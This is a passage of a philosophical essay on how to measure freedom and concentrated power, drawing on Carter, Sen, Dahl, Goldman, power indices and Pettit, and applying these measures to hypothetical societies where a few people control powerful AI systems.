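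Carter measures a person's freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, and uses the actions' extent in space and time to avoid dividing them arbitrarily. This is a serious answer to the problem of stability, because putting eight labels on the same product barely changes how anyone can move and so would add almost nothing to measured freedom.

The emphasis on combinations also suggests a reply to Taylor. Over four Sundays, a person can attend or skip each service, which makes 16 possible patterns, and a ban leaves only one of them. A red light delays a driver for a minute but leaves nearly all of the driver's plans for the month intact. A careful count might therefore find Albania less free, especially once it includes everything else the Albanian police prevented.

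But this reply shows only that the ban lasts longer than a red light, not that religion matters more than driving. A rule that closed one lane of a road for four Mondays would also reduce 16 patterns to one. A measure of physical extent also gives too little weight to important acts that take little movement. Marking one box on a ballot instead of another moves a pencil a few centimetres, and an order to a fleet of armed AI systems might take a few keystrokes. To weigh such acts properly, the measure has to include their consequences, and the observer then has to say which consequences count and for how much.

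### Power over behaviour and issues that matter

People worried about concentrated power may not need to measure freedom. Power over others concerns what people do, which researchers can observe without a theory of human nature. Dahl estimated how much a threat changes the probability that a student reads a book, and did not have to decide whether reading contributes to a good life.

Sen himself gives a reason to separate measurement from evaluation. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) distinguishes how much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to that person's well-being, and how it bears on what is good for society. Just as one can measure a fever without a theory of health, one might measure how concentrated power is and leave others to judge how bad that is.

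Comparing power is difficult when one person has power over many things and another has power over a few. Suppose one official can decide the colour of 50 street signs, and another can close a region's only hospital. Each is certain to get their way, so adding up the changes in probability that each can make gives the first official 50 times as much power. Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) analyses power in terms of issues and whether a person could get the outcome they wanted on each. On this approach, someone's overall power depends partly on how much the issues matter to people, which would put the second official far ahead.

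Goldman's point shows that a total needs weights, but the weights need not come from a list of human capacities. They could come from the people affected, for example from how much each would give up to keep the hospital open. This avoids telling anyone what to care about. However, a rich person can offer more for a trivial benefit than a poor person can offer for a vital one, and people who have lived without a hospital may have stopped expecting one. Correcting for either problem requires a view about what people need, whether or not they ask for it.

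The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues in *Amartya Sen as paternalist* that Sen's idea of adaptive preferences tends towards a dangerous paternalism, because it casts doubt on whether people's choices show what they value. Critics also call lists of capacities parochial when a few academics in rich countries write them for everyone. These are good reasons not to set policy automatically from an index, but they are weaker objections to measurement, since recording that someone has no effective vote does not force that person to vote. Measuring without a list doesn't remove the observer's influence either, because someone still has to decide which options or issues to record.

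### Preferences in power indices

Researchers who study voting have disagreed about whether a measure of power may depend on what people want. Their dispute is a useful test of how far one can measure power without a theory of human capacities.

Suppose the three shareholders in the earlier case, with 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, are deciding how to divide some money, and a proposal needs 51 percent to pass. The largest shareholder can offer almost nothing to either of the others, who will accept because the largest shareholder will otherwise turn to the third. The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén considered a game with this structure and concluded that the two smaller players are close to powerless, although the raw Banzhaf index gives each of them 1/4.

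Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler object that the smaller players could still refuse. In a chapter of Braham's book, they imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop that holds a recording of a Wagner opera. Crusoe dislikes Wagner and will never play the recording, but he is able to. Similarly, the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if no president ever vetoes a bill. The philosopher Peter Morriss used the term *exercise fallacy* for the mistake of inferring that people lack an ability because they don't use it. Braham and Holler conclude that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences about the outcome.

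Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what one person can bring about depends on what others will do. What others do depends on their own preferences and on what they think the first person wants. For example, how much Muammar Gaddafi could buy abroad with his oil money depended on what foreign governments believed he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. His preferences therefore affected his power through other people's reactions to them.

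Napel and Widgrén also doubt that anyone can separate "cannot" from "will not". Braham and Holler would remove an option from a person's list if a phobia made it psychologically impossible. Someone terrified of lifts therefore lacks the option of taking one, while someone who always climbs the stairs for exercise still has that option. But fear comes in degrees, and there is no obvious point at which a strong dislike becomes an inability.

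The two sides are closer than this suggests. Braham and Holler exclude only the preferences of the person whose power they are measuring, and explicitly set aside the question of other people's. Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns possible outcomes, not how much anyone enjoys them. They criticise an earlier index by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues for treating a player's average satisfaction as power, although Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) continued to defend it in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. Braham's introduction illustrates the problem with using satisfaction through the example of a slave whose wishes always match the master's. The slave gets everything he wants but may have no power at all.

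Neither side relies on a view about which human capacities matter. Napel and Widgrén use preferences to predict what people will do, not to judge whether it is good for them. This supports the view that power over decisions can be measured without an account of capacities. But both sides start from a fixed set of outcomes, such as whether a bill passes. No agenda lists the decisions that AI might let a few people control, so anyone measuring that power has to choose which decisions to include.

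### Three test cases

Three imaginary societies show what different measures would miss:

| Case | Index of unmet needs | Count of attainable goals | Shares of control over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaccountable ruler meets everyone's needs | zero, unless the list includes political influence | high, if the ruler grants requests | one holder has everything |
| Everyone's capacities rise while the gap widens | falls, or stays at zero | rises for everyone | rises if the gap brings control |
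| An owner never uses a decisive advantage | no change | no change, if the model assumes restraint | depends on whether unused abilities count |

In the first society, a single ruler controls the AI systems that provide food, housing, medicine and interesting work. A measure of needs that covers only these goods would record complete success. The political theorist Brian Barry would have called the subjects lucky, not powerful. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses his definition of power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, and these subjects get good outcomes only because the ruler happens to provide them.

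In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody can interfere in a person's choices at will, without having to answer for it. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel and nobody could stop it. The ruler's subjects are also unfree, however well they live.

Carter and the philosopher Matthew Kramer have replied that an ordinary measure of freedom can take account of this danger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the ruler turns on the population. The chance of 20 years without an attack is about 82 percent, so a measure of long-term prospects would show a loss. The subjects may also have to flatter the ruler to stay safe. If they can criticise the ruler or keep their homes, but not both, they have lost a combination of options that free citizens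 have.

This reply covers most realistic cases, since real rulers are neither perfectly predictable nor indifferent to criticism. Pettit answers that the subjects would be dominated even if the ruler were certain to be kind, because their good life would still depend on another person's will. Anyone who shares that view needs to measure both how likely the ruler is to do harm and who could stop the ruler.

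Finding out whether anyone could stop the ruler requires facts about courts, armies and control of AI systems, but not a list of human capacities. Pettit does, however, need something like a list to say how serious the domination is, because a ruler who could change the national anthem at will is less alarming than one who could take away people's homes. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he concentrates on basic liberties, meaning choices that everyone could make and enjoy at the same time. This resembles Macpherson's restriction to capacities that people can develop without stopping others from developing theirs.

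The second society is harder to judge. AI makes everyone healthier and better informed, but a few companies gain much more than anyone else. Whether this matters depends on what people do with their new abilities. A patient who can get better medical advice is better off even if a billionaire gets better advice still. In a contest, however, a person's ability relative to their opponent's matters more than its absolute level. Suppose a worker and a company are in a legal dispute, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined ability to prepare a case. If the worker's ability rises from 1 to 4 and the company's from 3 to 36, the worker's chance of winning falls from 25 to 10 percent, even though their ability has quadrupled.

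A measure of concentration can show that the gap has widened without an account of capacities. To say whether the worker has become less powerful, an observer also needs to know which activities are contests. To say how much this matters, the observer needs to know which contests affect important parts of life. Losing more often at online chess is not comparable to losing more often in court. So the case supports those who want an account of capacities, but only if the measure is meant to show how people are faring.

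In the third society, a company has an AI system that could disable any government's computers, but its owner never uses it or threatens to. Braham and Holler's argument implies that the owner has the power anyway. Napel and Widgrén would give zero weight to situations that could not arise if everyone pursued their aims rationally, so an owner who had nothing to gain from using the system might score close to zero.

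The better approach depends on the purpose. The owner's intentions are relevant to a forecast of next year's events, but they are a poor basis for judging whether the arrangement is safe, because the owner could change their mind, sell the company or die. Restraints that other people impose reduce the owner's power whatever the owner wants, as when a court could seize the system before anyone used it.

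This case also shows the limits of measuring power over people from their behaviour alone. An observer cannot directly estimate Dahl's M for an owner who has never acted, though there may be indirect evidence. If the chance that parliament regulates the company fell from 60 to 20 percent once the system existed, because ministers are afraid of it, the advantage may have changed their behaviour without a threat. But if nobody outside the company knows about the system, their behaviour will not change in response to it, and only an inspection could reveal the power. A list of capacities would not help, since nobody has lost any yet.

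### Agreement between lists

We can depend less on a particular list by accepting only the comparisons on which every reasonable list agrees. Foster developed a version of this idea for preferences. In this version, one menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every preference the person might turn out to have.

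Such a ranking can compare some menus even when the preferences behind it conflict on every pair of options. In one of Foster's examples, a film fan named Kamala wants dancing on some nights and fighting on others, and she ranks four films in exactly opposite orders in the two moods. In either mood, a menu of the films with the most dancing and the most fighting is better for her than a menu of the other two.

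The same approach could work for lists of capacities and their weights. Suppose a country scores 6 for health and 6 for political participation, and AI changes the scores to 9 and 2. On a weighted average, the country is worse off if health gets less than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 percent. If every reasonable set of weights gives health between 30 and 50 percent, the change is a loss under all of them, and nobody has to choose among them. If the reasonable range extends to 70 percent, the change is a gain under some reasonable weights and a loss under others, so the method can't determine whether the country is worse off.

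The approach would also work for the example of the government that abolished elections and free speech while shops introduced three brands of washing liquid. As long as every acceptable list includes political participation and free speech, and none includes brands, the change counts as a loss on all of them.

Someone still has to decide which lists are reasonable. If any preference is acceptable, including a preference for washing liquid above everything else, one menu ranks above another only if it contains every option in the other and more. Very few real societies could be compared this way. The method therefore needs a judgement about human capacities, but a weaker and less controversial one than choosing a single list with fixed weights would require.

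### All-purpose means

The philosopher John Rawls instead used *primary goods*, which are things a rational person is supposed to want whatever else they want. As Sen summarises them, they include basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. An index of these goods would not depend on a view about whether people should paint, pray or play football, and would leave each person responsible for their own aims.

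Primary goods, such as income and positions of authority, are attractive for measuring concentration because people can have more or less of them, so it at least makes sense to ask who has the most. They are also less open to the charge of paternalism than a list of capacities is. But a measure based on them still needs weights, because someone has to decide how much income makes up for exclusion from office.

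Sen's objection to comparing people by their resources applies to primary goods too, since people differ in what they can do with the same means. Average income can mislead even for whole countries. In 1984, South Africa's gross national product per person was $2,340 and Sri Lanka's was $360, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen credits much of Sri Lanka's success to public food and health programmes. Although life expectancy measures what people achieve rather than what they are free to do, he thinks it is a reasonable guide to that freedom because almost everyone who has the chance to live longer takes it.

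The objection also applies to AI, as in the case of the employer and employee with the same AI model. Including the powers of office in the index corrects for only some of the difference between them, because the value of each good depends on the others a person holds. For example, a high income gives a person more influence where they can also buy a newspaper or fund a campaign.

### A floor of capacities and a separate measure of control

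The most practical compromise is to report two results separately. One would show how many people fall below a minimum level of essential capacities, as an Alkire-Foster index does. The other would show how concentrated control over decisions is. Together they would accurately describe the first society, which would score well on capacities and get the worst possible score on concentration.

A floor requires less agreement than a complete account of a good life. People who disagree about the importance of art or play can still agree that nobody should lack food, medical care or protection from violence. Reporting the share of people below the floor separately from the concentration of control also avoids having to decide how much food makes up for a lost vote. But readers often can't rank societies from the two results alone. If 2 percent of people in one country fall below the floor and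 control has an HHI of 9,000, while in another country the figures are 10 percent and 1,500, readers have to decide which is worse.

The measure of control still has to specify which decisions it covers, and the floor can help with that. Goldman's approach suggests giving more weight to issues that matter more to people, and a simple version would count only decisions that could push someone below the floor. Suppose a software company makes 90 decisions about the layout of government websites, and an agency makes 10 about who receives an income. If the measure counts all 100 decisions, the company has 90 percent of the control and the HHI is 8,200. If it counts only the 10 that could leave people without enough to live on, the agency has all the control and the HHI is 10,000.

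This approach uses an account of essential needs to choose which decisions the measure covers, and the rest of the measurement can be done without one. It suits people who fear that a few others will control what they depend on. It would not suit someone who objects to being ruled even on matters that affect nobody's needs, and who would want the measure to cover every public decision. In either case, the measure has to include decisions that an actor could make but never has, or it would leave out the owner with the unused advantage.
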